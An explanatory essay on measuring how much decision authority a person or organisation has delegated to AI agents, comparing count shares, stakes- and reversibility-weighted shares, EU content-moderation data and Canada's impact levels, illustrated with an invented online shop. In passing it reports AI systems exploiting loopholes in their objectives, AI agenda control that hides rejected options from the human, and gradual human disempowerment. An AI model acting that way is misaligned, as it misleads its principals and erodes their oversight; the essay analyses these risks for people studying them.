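# Measuring how much decision authority a person or organisation has handed to AI

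## What does it mean to hand a decision to AI, and what would the total be a total of?

Delegation means letting another party make a decision that would otherwise be one's own. People have long delegated to employees, lawyers and committees, and they now also delegate to AI agents. These are programs that choose their own next steps and act through other software, for example by sending a message, paying a bill or running a command. Each such action is a tool call. The principal is the person or organisation that passes its authority to the agent and on whose behalf the agent acts.

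People and organisations tend to hand decisions to AI little by little. A shopkeeper might let an agent answer customers' questions, then issue refunds once that goes well, and some months later reorder stock, without ever deciding how much of the business it should run. There is little guidance on how to measure the total. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) report that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. Their study for the policy institute RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, instead models which groups of humans and AIs can settle a matter between them. Measuring the total is difficult partly because "handing a decision to AI" covers several different acts, and a principal can perform one without the others.

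### The right to decide and the control of what happens

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes delegation from breaking a job into parts, because whoever delegates also assigns responsibility and authority, so that somebody has to answer for the result.

In economics, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its example, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Each layer largely exercises the decision rights of the layer above it.

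In their explanation, real authority depends on who knows what. A subordinate studies the possible projects and proposes one. The principal may study them too, and her chance of becoming informed depends on her effort. If she becomes informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate wanted. Otherwise, her best move is to approve his proposal, because some projects would do her serious harm, she cannot tell which, and his interests overlap with hers enough to make his proposal a better bet than a blind pick. In that case he has real authority but no formal authority, since she could overrule him at any time but has good reason not to.

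This can happen even to a diligent principal if checking takes a lot of time or effort. It can also happen when the subordinate is an AI, though an AI's proposals can drift from the principal's interest for different reasons. Tomašev and colleagues point to designers who give a system an imperfect objective, and to systems that exploit loopholes in the objective they have. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, written at the Bank for International Settlements, applies the distinction between formal and real authority directly to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the sign-off.

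Park's results also make it harder to say who receives the authority. Companies mostly rent their AI from a vendor that has already tuned it towards certain values. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after such tuning, on decision scenarios with two options each. The tuned version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it legitimate grounds to. Some of the control that a firm gives up by following such advice therefore goes to the vendor. The experiments tested only what models recommend, so they don't show how often managers follow the advice.

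Real authority is hard to measure because, unlike formal authority, it leaves few records. Contracts, signatures and software settings document who had the right to decide, but an observer has to infer who had control from behaviour, such as how much the principal examined before approving and how often she changed anything. A total based only on records could stay the same for years while control shifted.

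### Doing the work, reviewing it, deciding

A principal can also give away different parts of the same job. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has studied this in the companies that build the most advanced AI, which increasingly use AI agents to develop the next generation of models. There Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, divide the process into three components:

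- doing the work, such as writing research code or preparing training data;
- reviewing the work, which includes watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of what they produce;
- deciding, which includes choosing research directions and giving the go-ahead for consequential steps such as a costly training run or the release of a model.

They judge that the companies have handed over almost all of the work to AI and are quickly handing over review. Decision-making has shifted least, since senior people still set the broad direction and approve steps that would be hard to undo. So one can accurately describe the same company as almost fully automated, based on who writes the code, or as firmly under human direction, based on who approves releases.

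*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) contains an older version of this division, from organisational economics. Fama and Jensen break a decision into four steps: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation, and monitoring. They group initiation with implementation as "decision management", and ratification with monitoring as "decision control". They hypothesise that when the people who manage decisions do not bear the financial consequences, the organisations that survive give decision control to other people. An AI agent loses nothing when a purchase goes bad, so by that reasoning ratification and monitoring are the steps a principal should be slowest to give it.

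The two schemes disagree on one point. Pistillo and colleagues count choosing what to investigate as part of deciding, whereas Fama and Jensen treat generating proposals as part of management, along with execution. The Apollo version seems safer for AI, because a principal who keeps the final choice but lets an AI draw up the proposals chooses only among the options it gives her. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this agenda control and says it is practically invisible, because people never learn of the options the AI left out. Counting approvals would attribute every such decision to the human.

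AI users seem to make similar distinctions without any theory. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and where authority over consequential decisions should stay. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes decision authority in supply chains as a continuum. An agent has the most influence over the whole system at the far end, where it coordinates the activities of many other parties.

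Delegation to AI comes in degrees, so counting delegated decisions requires a rule for who made each one. A simple rule credits a decision to whichever party's act took effect without anyone else's approval. Under this rule, the AI decides when it sends a refund on its own, but the human decides when the AI recommends a contract for them to sign. The rule follows formal authority and is easy to apply, but it misses rubber-stamping, so the count needs to be read alongside other figures.

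### Decisions made and permissions held

Suppose someone has a credit card with a limit of 5,000 euros and spends 80 euros in March. Adding the two numbers would make no sense, because spending is a flow, measured over a period, while the limit is a stock, measured at a given moment.

Delegated authority also has a flow and a stock. The flow is the set of decisions the AI makes in a month or a year. The stock is the set of permissions it holds, especially standing permissions, which let it act repeatedly without asking each time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, describes a case where Alice lets an agent trade up to 50,000 dollars between two dates, after which the permission expires. If the agent makes a single trade of 200 dollars in that time, the flow is one small decision, but the agent's reach, the most it could do under its current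 permissions, was far larger. The trade still stands after the permission expires.

Flow can be high while stock is low, and the reverse. An agent with no access to money may answer thousands of messages a day, while an agent with full access to a company's main database may do nothing for weeks. Pistillo and colleagues therefore treat the two separately. One axis is how autonomously AI carries out tasks, graded on a six-step scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The other is what agents may use without asking, such as computing power for experiments of their own choosing. They place the most severe risks where both are high. They compare an agent whose task is to make code run faster, which makes operational choices about efficiency, with an automated researcher that can design new models and so could shape how a successor is trained and tested.

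An audit of a month's decisions can look reassuring even though the AI's permissions have grown. The opposite also happens, when a person or organisation tightens the AI's permissions but the AI makes more decisions than before. Any statement about how much has been delegated therefore needs to give either the period over which decisions were counted or the date on which the permissions applied.

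### Why anyone would want the sum

Handovers that are each small and sensible could together weaken people's influence over the economy and the state, which is a reason to measure the total. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and governments have to keep taxpayers productive. In this account, as AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, firms and governments replace people in one role after another, and those that hold back lose ground to those that do not. Together, these replacements remove the dependence that gave people leverage, and losing influence over the economy makes it harder to keep influence over the state. The argument doesn't require a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an AI that seeks power. Because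 no single step would cause alarm, the paper calls for researchers to detect and quantify the loss. Its proposed measures include the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised AI spending.

That argument is about whole societies, and much of it is forecast, so it does not show that a shop owner who lets AI reply to her customers has lost anything. Aghion and Tirole treat delegation as an often worthwhile trade in which the principal gives up some control and gets more initiative from the subordinate. Boudreaux tells RAND that in many ways his agency has grown with AI, because he can now build software he never could before. Kulveit and colleagues say it is still an open question how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement. So a rising total is only a reason to investigate further.

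A plainer reason to want the sum applies to a single principal. Her attention does not grow with the number of things she is responsible for. Aghion and Tirole describe a principal with formal authority over so many activities that she has little time to learn about any of them, and she ends up endorsing projects she would have rejected had she looked. If she hands an AI one more task under her supervision, she keeps every right she had, but the hours she spends checking it come out of the hours she spent checking the old tasks. She therefore loses some control over the old tasks, even though nothing about them has changed. Reviewing the new task on its own would not reveal this loss, because it depends on her total load.

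Four families of measure could stand behind a total:

- Counts divide the decisions the AI settled in a period by all the decisions settled in that period.
- Weighted shares do the same after giving each decision a weight for how much depends on it, and in some versions for how much of that could be recovered if the decision were wrong.
- Measures of scope look at standing permissions and estimate the most the AI could do, whether or not it has done it.
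- Override frequency is the share of the AI's decisions that the principal changes or reverses, taken either over all of them or only over those she reviewed.

The weights have a basis in research on delegation. Tomašev and colleagues list criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are) and reversibility among the features of a task that should determine how it is handed over. Boudreaux tells RAND that the trends he would watch include scope, override frequency and how much time people have to decide. Pistillo and colleagues hold that no single measure can reliably show how far a handover has gone.

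### An invented shop

A small example lets us compare the measures on the same facts. The shop, its owner and all the figures are invented. Dana runs an online shop with the help of one AI agent, and they make 1,000 decisions between them in one month. A decision's stake is the amount of money that depends on it.

| Kind of decision | Number in the month | Stake of each (euros) | Settled by the AI | Settled by Dana |
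|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer replies | 900 | 2 | 900 | 0 |
| Refunds | 80 | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Stock orders | 18 | 1,000 | 9 | 9 |
| Contracts | 2 | 40,000 | 0 | 2 |

The AI can make payments from an account that holds 60,000 euros. Of the 969 decisions the AI settled, Dana examined 40 and reversed 2. Dana signed both contracts, but she signed one without reading it, on the AI's recommendation.

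The table credits that contract to Dana because she had the formal authority and her signature made it binding. By Aghion and Tirole's definition, the AI had the real authority over those 40,000 euros, but the shop's records would be the same if she had read every page.

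## What counts as one decision?

The simplest measure of how much a principal has handed over is the count share:

count share = decisions the AI settled in a period ÷ all decisions in that period

In Dana's shop the AI settled 969 of the month's 1,000 decisions, or 96.9%. Anyone with the shop's records could repeat the calculation without judging which decisions matter. But the percentage depends on what counts as one decision, and counting each reply as one was a choice.

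Other ways of counting are just as defensible. A reply to an unhappy customer might involve choosing whether to apologise, whether to offer compensation and what delivery date to promise. Someone who counts those separately gets three decisions per reply. Someone else might argue that Dana made the only real decision about replies when she told the AI to write them, and that the AI has been carrying out that instruction.

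| Counting rule for the replies | Settled by the AI | All decisions | Count share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reply is one decision | 969 | 1,000 | 96.9% |
| Each reply is three decisions | 2,769 | 2,800 | 98.9% |
| All replies follow from one decision by Dana | 69 | 101 | 68.3% |

Outside AI, too, the count depends on how finely decisions are divided. Psychologists who asked people how many food decisions they make in a day got a far higher total when they asked about each part of a meal separately.

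Even if Dana always uses the same unit, the trend she measures can depend on which unit she chose. Suppose that next month she answers 40 of the 900 customers herself and lets the AI settle all 80 refunds and all 18 stock orders. If each reply is one decision, the AI's share falls from 96.9% to 95.8%, so Dana seems to have taken some authority back. If we instead treat the AI's replies as carrying out her one instruction, the AI settles 98 decisions out of 141, and its share rises from 68.3% to 69.5%.

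### Counting freedoms and counting decisions

Political philosophers have argued about a similar problem, whether separate freedoms can be added up to a total. People often describe one country as freer than another, which seems to imply that they can. Charles Taylor attacked this idea in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (2012), an essay first published in 1979. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Only some people worship in public, while nearly everyone in London has to stop at lights several times a day. So if we counted the acts that each state prevents, Albania might come out as the freer country. Taylor found this absurd. He argued that freedom of religion matters more than freedom to drive through a junction, and that we can't judge how free people are without judging which of their purposes are significant.

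Ian Carter defended measuring freedom in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) and explained his reasoning in an interview with Costella, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021). Liberals ask for "equal" or "the most extensive" liberty, so they seem to value freedom as such, in addition to the freedom to do particular things. If so, it must matter how much freedom a person has overall. A measure that weights each freedom by the value of what it allows would miss this, because it would measure the value of worship, travel and so on. Carter concludes that a measure of overall freedom must contain no ethical terms.

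Measuring decision authority requires a way to measure how much action is open to a person, and so a way to tell where one action ends and the next begins. Philosophers call this the problem of individuating acts. For example, an AI that turns down a refund has sent an email, refused a request, applied the shop's returns policy and perhaps lost the shop a customer, which could count as one act or four. Carter looks at the physical dimensions of action, which helps because the event takes up the same space and time under all four descriptions.

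The economist Robert Sugden objected that any way of measuring action reflects somebody's values. Carter thinks this may be true but isn't a serious problem, because someone can choose a measure for ethical reasons without the measure itself containing ethical terms. This seems right for delegation too. Dana might count replies individually because she cares about every customer, but once she has chosen that unit, a stranger could do the counting.

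Taylor's objection applies to delegation almost unchanged. The 900 replies outweigh the two contracts in the count share, much as traffic lights outweigh religion in Taylor's example, so 96.9% is a poor guide to how much of Dana's authority the AI holds. The raw count is still useful for narrower questions, such as whether she could check every decision. At one minute each, reviewing all 969 would take her more than 16 hours.

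Less of Carter's case carries over to delegation. Having a say in one's own affairs plausibly matters for its own sake, so a person who lets an AI plan her days, choose her reading and write to her friends might lose something even if each choice is trivial and turns out well. A total weighted by importance would barely reflect that loss. It is harder to believe that Dana minds who approves a refund, as long as the refund is correct. Carter's yardstick, the physical size of an action, doesn't help much in software either, where paying 40,000 euros takes no more effort than paying 4. Carter also measures the options open to a person, whether or not she uses them. The equivalent in delegation is the AI's reach, whereas the count share covers only what the AI did.

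Cote's doctoral thesis on the same debate, *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (2021), compares measuring freedom with measuring inflation. Economists agree that inflation is roughly how much prices have risen, but they disagree on how to average across different baskets of goods. Cote argues that disputes over measuring freedom go deeper because they are really disputes about what freedom is. Both kinds of dispute arise in the shop. The gap between 96.9% and 98.9% is like the disagreement over baskets, because both figures treat the AI as settling the replies. The 68.3% figure reflects the deeper kind of dispute, because it rests on a different view of who settled them.

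Cote also holds that in a measure of freedom, relations among the numbers, notably their order, differences and ratios, should match relations among the things measured. Dana's two months show that without a fixed unit, the count share isn't reliable even for order.

### Units that software provides

AI agents leave detailed logs, which contain several ready-made units.

| Unit | What it covers | What it overcounts | What it misses |
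|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | One action through software | Look-ups that settle nothing | Choices not to act; the scale of a command that changes thousands of records |
| Turn | One message from the principal, and everything the AI does before handing back | Clarifying questions and small talk | The difference between a one-line answer and hours of independent work |
| Session | One continuous stretch of work together | Sessions that the principal abandons | The number of separate matters the AI settled along the way |
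| Task | A job with a recognisable result, such as restocking the winter range | Repeated attempts at the same job | The choices inside the job |
| Project | A whole undertaking, such as building a new website | Very little | Nearly every choice after the first |

Tool calls are the easiest to collect, and Anthropic has sampled them to study how people use agents. But a single refund might take four calls to find the order, check the payment, send the money and email the customer, so the 60 refunds would count as 240 actions. If the AI refuses a refund, it may make no payment call, although the customer would regard the refusal as a decision.

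Calculating the AI's share of decisions also requires counting the human's decisions in the same unit, but people don't produce logs as they think. If Dana decides over breakfast to drop a supplier, she makes no tool call, so the AI's share of tool calls is close to 100% however much she decides. Lines of code avoid this problem because human and AI lines can be counted in the same way, which may be one reason AI companies like to report the share of their code that AI writes. But a line of code is a unit of work rather than a decision, and a programmer may have settled everything important about it before the AI wrote it.

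Tasks seem to be the best compromise for a single principal, since people and AIs both do them and a person can usually say when one is finished. But a principal can hand over a task to different degrees. Breunig's *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning* suggests recording both the share of tasks that people use AI for and how far they trust it with each kind of task. The three grades of trust are avoiding AI for the task, using it but checking the output carefully, and leaving the task to it completely. In one example, an expert programmer keeps AI away from the overall direction of a project, supervises it when it sets up the project or writes tests, and hands over small scripts. A single share of tasks "done with AI" would not distinguish the supervised tasks from those handed over completely.

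### Choices that the count leaves out

Any unit for counting decisions will miss choices that were never recorded as choices. The blogger benjosaur, in *Does the human still make the decision?*, describes building AI tools for a government under legal guidance to ensure that decision-making is not delegated to AI. Benjosaur argues that the obvious way to comply, having a human make the final decision, is flawed because earlier decisions determine what the final one is about.

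The example is a public consultation, in which a government asks for views on a proposed policy and may receive a huge number of responses. Officials want AI to label each response with its main themes. This seemingly clerical task requires judgement, because one can often summarise a response correctly in several ways and must decide which theme matters most. The labels then shape the story that officials tell about public opinion, which narrows the set of policies that seem reasonable. The minister makes the final choice among those policies, but the AI has already made part of the decision. In benjosaur's view, automating a step leaves human control intact only if the step involves no such judgement, as when software forwards every report of a certain kind to the same address.

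It is hard to tell from a single outcome whether people have lost control. Different officials would label the same responses differently and might recommend different policies, so an unusual result doesn't prove loss of control. benjosaur suggests instead comparing the whole spread of outcomes with AI to the spread without it. If people have lost control, the spread should change, although a changed spread doesn't by itself prove that they have.

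Adding the hidden choices to the count doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Dana's AI considered ten suppliers for each of her two contracts and showed her only one each time. The 18 rejections she never saw determined where 80,000 euros went. But if we count each one as a decision, the AI settled 987 of 1,018 decisions, and its share rises only from 96.9% to 97.0%.

### A public count of decisions

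The European Union measures something close to a count share on a very large scale. Under its Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give the user a statement of reasons. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the platform must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database. Here the platform is the principal, and each statement records one decision.

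In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions in these statements as fully automated.

The form that platforms fill in, set out in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, is more careful than most because it has separate fields for whether software found the content and how far software made the decision. A platform can therefore report that a machine flagged a post and a person removed it. One statement can also cover several measures, so a platform that takes down a video, stops the user's payments and suspends the account may file all of that as one decision.

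Even so, the 43% is hard to interpret, partly because one company dominates the total. Maynard, who built a search tool on top of the data, found in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, almost all of them about product listings. The average over 367 platforms therefore mostly reflects Google Shopping.

Platforms also use the automation labels differently. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. They found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of these decisions automatically. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the same eight platforms in the second half of 2025, when they filed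 630 million statements:

- TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated.
- Pinterest marked 99% as partially automated, although its own reports describe very high levels of full automation.
- Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automation.
- X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, but dated practically all of them to the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

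Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest filed about 64% of those 630 million statements. Because they marked almost nothing as fully automated, the fully automated share for the eight platforms together cannot be higher than about 36%, whatever their software did. The gap between the "vast majority" in the earlier study and this 36% ceiling may reflect a real change, or it may reflect a difference in how people apply the word "fully".

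A platform's own counts of its decisions can differ. Platforms record decisions in the EU's DSA Transparency Database and also publish summary reports, and the number of decisions taken on their own initiative under their own rules should be the same in both. For Facebook the figures are close, at 184 million in the database and 172 million in the report. For YouTube, excluding advertisements, the database shows 0.17 million and the report 29.95 million. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that companies produce the two sets of figures through partly separate processes. The number of statements Pinterest submits per user has also roughly quadrupled since the database opened, from about 0.5 to about 2 over a reporting period, for no obvious reason. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an earlier audit by Trujillo, Cresci and Fagni, cross-checked 353 million records from the first 100 days against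 the companies' own reports and found differences between platforms. The EU standardised the reports in July 2025, but many of the old problems remain.

The law's definition of a decision limits the data in two further ways. Platforms have to file a statement only when they restrict something, so the database leaves out every post that a system examined and left alone. If software examines a million posts and removes ten, the database shows ten decisions. The term "automated" also covers more than AI. Platforms find much terrorist and copyrighted material by matching files against a list of known ones, which involves little judgement.

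All this happened under a single law with a shared form and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Dana's job is easier because she can write one definition and apply it to everything. But the European experience is a good reason to distrust comparisons between firms that counted differently.

### When AI increases the number of decisions

The denominator, the total number of decisions, is also a problem. AI makes it easier to do things that nobody did before, so the total grows, and the AI's share can rise even if people still make every decision they made before.

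Suppose that before Dana had an agent she made 200 decisions a month: 100 replies, 80 refunds, 18 stock orders and 2 contracts. If she still makes all 200 herself and the agent answers 800 messages that she used to ignore, the agent's share of decisions by count rises from zero to 80%. Yet she has delegated nothing, because she would never have answered those messages herself.

Breunig illustrates the same distinction with online shopping. If people make more purchases online but the online share of their purchases stays the same, they must be buying more in total, so online shops are not simply replacing other shops. Neither the frequency nor the share shows this alone. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar point about AI companies, calling the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes which work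 a company does. Without AI, the company's staff would write less code and do more of other things.

One remedy is to measure what fraction of the decisions the principal used to settle now go to the AI. In the month from the first table, Dana settled only 31 decisions herself. If she really did settle 200 before, and the same 200 matters still come up, she has handed over 169 of them, or 84.5%, compared with a count share of 96.9%. This figure is closer to what "handing over" means, but it requires records from before the AI arrived, which most people and firms won't have kept. It also becomes less informative as the business changes.

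The ordinary share is still partly meaningful for the worry about whole societies, even when all the AI's work is new. The leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe could shrink if AI came to produce most of the economy's output, even if people kept doing exactly what they did before.

### Work done and authority held

Economists have encountered a related error in measuring how far a country has decentralised. They usually use the share of public money that regions and towns spend or collect. But a town may pay its teachers while national law sets their salaries and class sizes, so the spending counts as local even though the choice is largely national.

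Stegarescu (2004), in *Public Sector Decentralization*, built alternative measures for 23 OECD countries that account for whether local governments have power over their own taxes, and tracked how those powers changed over time. The common measures considerably overestimated decentralisation, but most of the countries had still become more decentralised over three decades. Gianelle, Sacchi and colleagues (2026) built finer indicators for 22 countries, which separate regions from municipalities and focus on how much autonomy each has over items in its budget.

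The count share makes the same mistake when it credits the AI with every decision that took effect through it. Suppose Dana has a written rule to refund anything that comes back unopened within 30 days. Of the 60 refunds that the AI settled, 45 fell under this rule, so the AI had no choice in them. If we credit those 45 to Dana, the AI's share drops from 96.9% to 92.4%. Following Stegarescu, one would look for the decisions in which the AI could have acted differently within its instructions. That takes more effort than reading a log, because somebody has to compare each decision with the rules in force at the time and find out where those rules came from. If the AI drafted the 30-day rule and Dana approved it without reading it, there is a good case for crediting the 45 refunds to the AI.

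## How can a trivial decision be weighed against a grave one?

The count share treats a two-euro reply and a 40,000-euro contract as equals. The obvious fix is to give each decision a weight for how much depends on it, and then divide weights instead of decisions:

stakes-weighted share = total weight of the decisions the AI settled ÷ total weight of all decisions

The stakes in euros from Dana's month can serve as the weights.

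| Kind of decision | Stakes of all decisions (euros) | Stakes of those the AI settled (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer replies | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Refunds | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Stock orders | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| Contracts | 80,000 | 0 |
| Total | 103,800 | 13,800 |

The AI's share is 13,800 out of 103,800 euros, or 13.3%, compared with 96.9% by number of decisions. Because the contracts make up most of the total, the AI's share would have been only 22.9% even if it had settled every reply, refund and stock order.

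If we credit the AI with the contract that it recommended and Dana signed without reading, its share by euros rises to 51.8% (53,800 of 103,800 euros), while its share by number of decisions rises only from 96.9% to 97.0%.

We could also split the credit. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models an organisation that blends an AI's recommendation with one from a process it has already validated. The AI's recommendation gets a weight between 0 (ignored) and 1 (followed completely). Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, uses a similar device to study whether the people affected by a decision had a say in it, scoring each party's influence from 0 to 1 and weighting it by that party's stake. Borrowing the idea gives a more general formula:

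stakes-weighted share = sum of (weight × the AI's influence) ÷ sum of weights

If the AI's influence on the unread contract was 0.5, its share is 32.6%. Dixon's main application is investment, where a fund can buy a blend. Dana can't sign half a contract, so the 0.5 would be a guess. Farzulla suggests asking how often the outcome would change if one party's input changed and everything else stayed the same. If Dana would have signed whatever the AI put in front of her, the AI's influence was close to 1.

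The two-euro value of a reply is also a guess. A customer who gets a rude answer may never come back, so someone else might reasonably value a reply at 20 euros. The replies together would then weigh as much as all the stock orders, and the AI's share would rise from 13.3% to 25%, with both contracts still credited to Dana.

### Counting only what nobody could undo

A bad decision doesn't always cost the whole stake. Dana can send unsold stock back to the supplier for a fee, but customers rarely return a refund. The reversibility-weighted share counts only the part of each stake that she could not recover:

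reversibility-weighted share = sum of (stake × unrecoverable fraction) over the AI's decisions ÷ the same sum over all decisions

| Kind of decision | Unrecoverable fraction | All decisions (euros) | Settled by the AI (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer replies | 0.1 | 180 | 180 |
| Refunds | 1 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Stock orders | 0.3 | 5,400 | 2,700 |
| Contracts | 0.8 | 64,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 73,580 | 5,880 |

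This gives the AI 8.0%, or 51.5% with the unread contract.

The part of the stake that can't be recovered may be a better guide to authority than the full stake, because a principal who can still undo a decision keeps some control over it. As long as the supplier will take the goods back, the AI's stock order works much like a proposal that goes ahead unless Dana objects. Several proposals for governing AI agents also treat reversible actions differently. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) suggests that people may delegate routine, reversible actions broadly but may need stronger authorisation for costly or hard-to-reverse ones. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) formalises a related idea by requiring more confidence that the agent has permission for more severe actions. In its examples, an agent may hold an air fare, which it can release later, but not buy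 the ticket.

The word "reversible" is somewhat ambiguous. Tomašev and colleagues list sending an external email as irreversible, along with executing a trade and deleting a database, presumably because nobody can unsend an email. The fraction of 0.1 for Dana's replies instead measures the loss that remains after she has sent an apology. If we treat the replies as fully irreversible, the AI's share rises from 8.0% to 10.0%.

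A bigger problem is that somebody has to notice the mistake in time. Dana examined only 40 of the AI's 969 decisions. If the supplier accepts returns for two weeks and she doesn't look at an order for a month, the order is as final as a refund. If she never checked the AI's decisions in time, making them all final in practice, but still caught her own mistakes, the AI's share would be 13,800 out of 81,500 euros, or 16.9%, about twice the 8.0% in the table. The fractions should therefore reflect what the principal would recover given how closely she watches, which is harder to find out than the supplier's returns policy.

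### Reversible steps that add up

The formula also assumes that decisions don't interact. Suppose the AI gradually moves the shop's orders from three suppliers to one, because that supplier is slightly cheaper each time. Dana could return any single order, but after a year the other two suppliers have closed her account and the remaining one raises its prices. At nine orders a month and 300 unrecoverable euros each, the year's orders add up to 32,400 euros, which doesn't include the loss of the other two suppliers.

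Armesto and Kolb similarly argue that an agent may be authorised to take each step in a sequence but not all of them together. The sequence therefore needs its own test, covering things like cumulative risk and whether undoing one step depends on undoing another. For example, an institution might allow someone to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. They don't give a method for calculating cumulative risk.

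This gap could be important for AI agents, since almost everything they do seems reversible one step at a time: Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled to be irreversible. One could treat "which suppliers does the shop depend on?" as a decision in its own right, with its own weight. The trouble is that nobody made that decision at any particular moment, so it won't appear in a log unless somebody goes looking for it. (Whether Dana could take back the AI's permission to order stock is a separate question from whether she could undo the orders.)

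### Weights from money

A shop can most easily weight its decisions by money, but it's not obvious which sum to use. The contracts are worth 40,000 euros each. If Dana needed both services anyway and rival suppliers had quoted within 5% of the price, though, choosing the wrong supplier would have cost her at most 2,000 euros. A bad stock order could still waste the full 1,000 euros if nobody wanted the goods. With the contracts weighted at 2,000 euros each, the AI's decisions account for 13,800 of the 27,800 euros, or 49.6%, even though it decided neither contract.

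Both figures are defensible. The 13.3% reflects how much money the AI's decisions involved, and the 49.6% is closer to how much difference its judgement could make. Farzulla says that a stake may represent the expected loss "over a declared contrast", meaning that whoever assigns the weight should say what the alternative was. In principle, the second approach seems a better measure of authority, because a choice between two nearly identical offers gives little power to whoever makes it. It also takes much more work, since somebody has to estimate what would have happened otherwise for every kind of decision.

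A monetary proxy can also miss things such as dignity, rights and irreversible harm, according to Farzulla. If the AI's reply to one customer reveals another customer's home address, the reply still has a value of two euros in the table.

### Weights from expert scores

Another option is to ask people who know the business to rate the gravity of each kind of decision from "very low" to "very high". Safety engineers do something similar with risk matrices, grids that combine a rating for how often something happens with a rating for how bad it is.

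To calculate a share, we have to turn the ratings into numbers. Suppose Dana rates replies very low, refunds low, stock orders medium and contracts very high. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several ways to number five ratings. Three of them give the following results when both contracts are credited to Dana.

| Numbers for the five ratings | Reply | Refund | Stock order | Contract | AI's share |
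|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 93.1% |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 90.7% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 62.9% |

Dana's opinions are the same in all three rows. Starting the scale at 0 instead of 1 lowers the share by 30 percentage points, because the 900 replies then have no weight. None of the three shares is close to the 13.3% found by weighting decisions by money, because even a score of 16 makes a contract count as only 16 replies, whereas its value in euros equals that of 20,000 replies.

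Krisper uses a standard classification of scales to explain the underlying problem. An ordinal scale, like places in a race, gives only an order. Adding requires known distances between the steps, and dividing also requires a true zero, as with weight or length. The stakes-weighted share adds and then divides, so it needs a scale with both, which ratings from "very low" to "very high" don't provide.

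The best-known criticism of such scores is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller one. Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which one fuel tank leaks an ounce five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military safety standard, the first gets a medium score and the second a high one, even though the first leaks 52.5 pounds a week.

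Cox also finds that when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, a matrix can lead to decisions worse than random ones. Delegated decisions tend to fit this pattern, because the frequent ones are mostly trivial and the grave ones are mostly rare. Dana knows her true counts, so she would have to score only severity, but an organisation that also scored frequency would face the full problem.

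Experts can still help by estimating quantities, such as how many euros a bad reply could cost, rather than assigning grades.

### Weights from the law: Canada's impact levels

Some governments sort automated decisions by how grave they are. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assign each automated decision system one of four levels before using it. Level I decisions often have impacts that are "reversible and brief", and Level IV decisions often have impacts that are "irreversible and perpetual". The level determines the safeguards. A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

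Departments find the level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 scored questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. A score of up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. A department that scores at least 80% on a separate set of questions about safeguards can deduct 15% from its risk score.

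Canada's impact levels depend on much more than reversibility and duration, so they are not ready-made weights for those two factors. The 20 questions about impact, which include reversibility and duration, are worth up to 52 points, while the 16 questions about data are worth up to 55. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also broadened the descriptions of the levels, keeping reversibility and duration but adding the context in which the system operates and the risk from its data.

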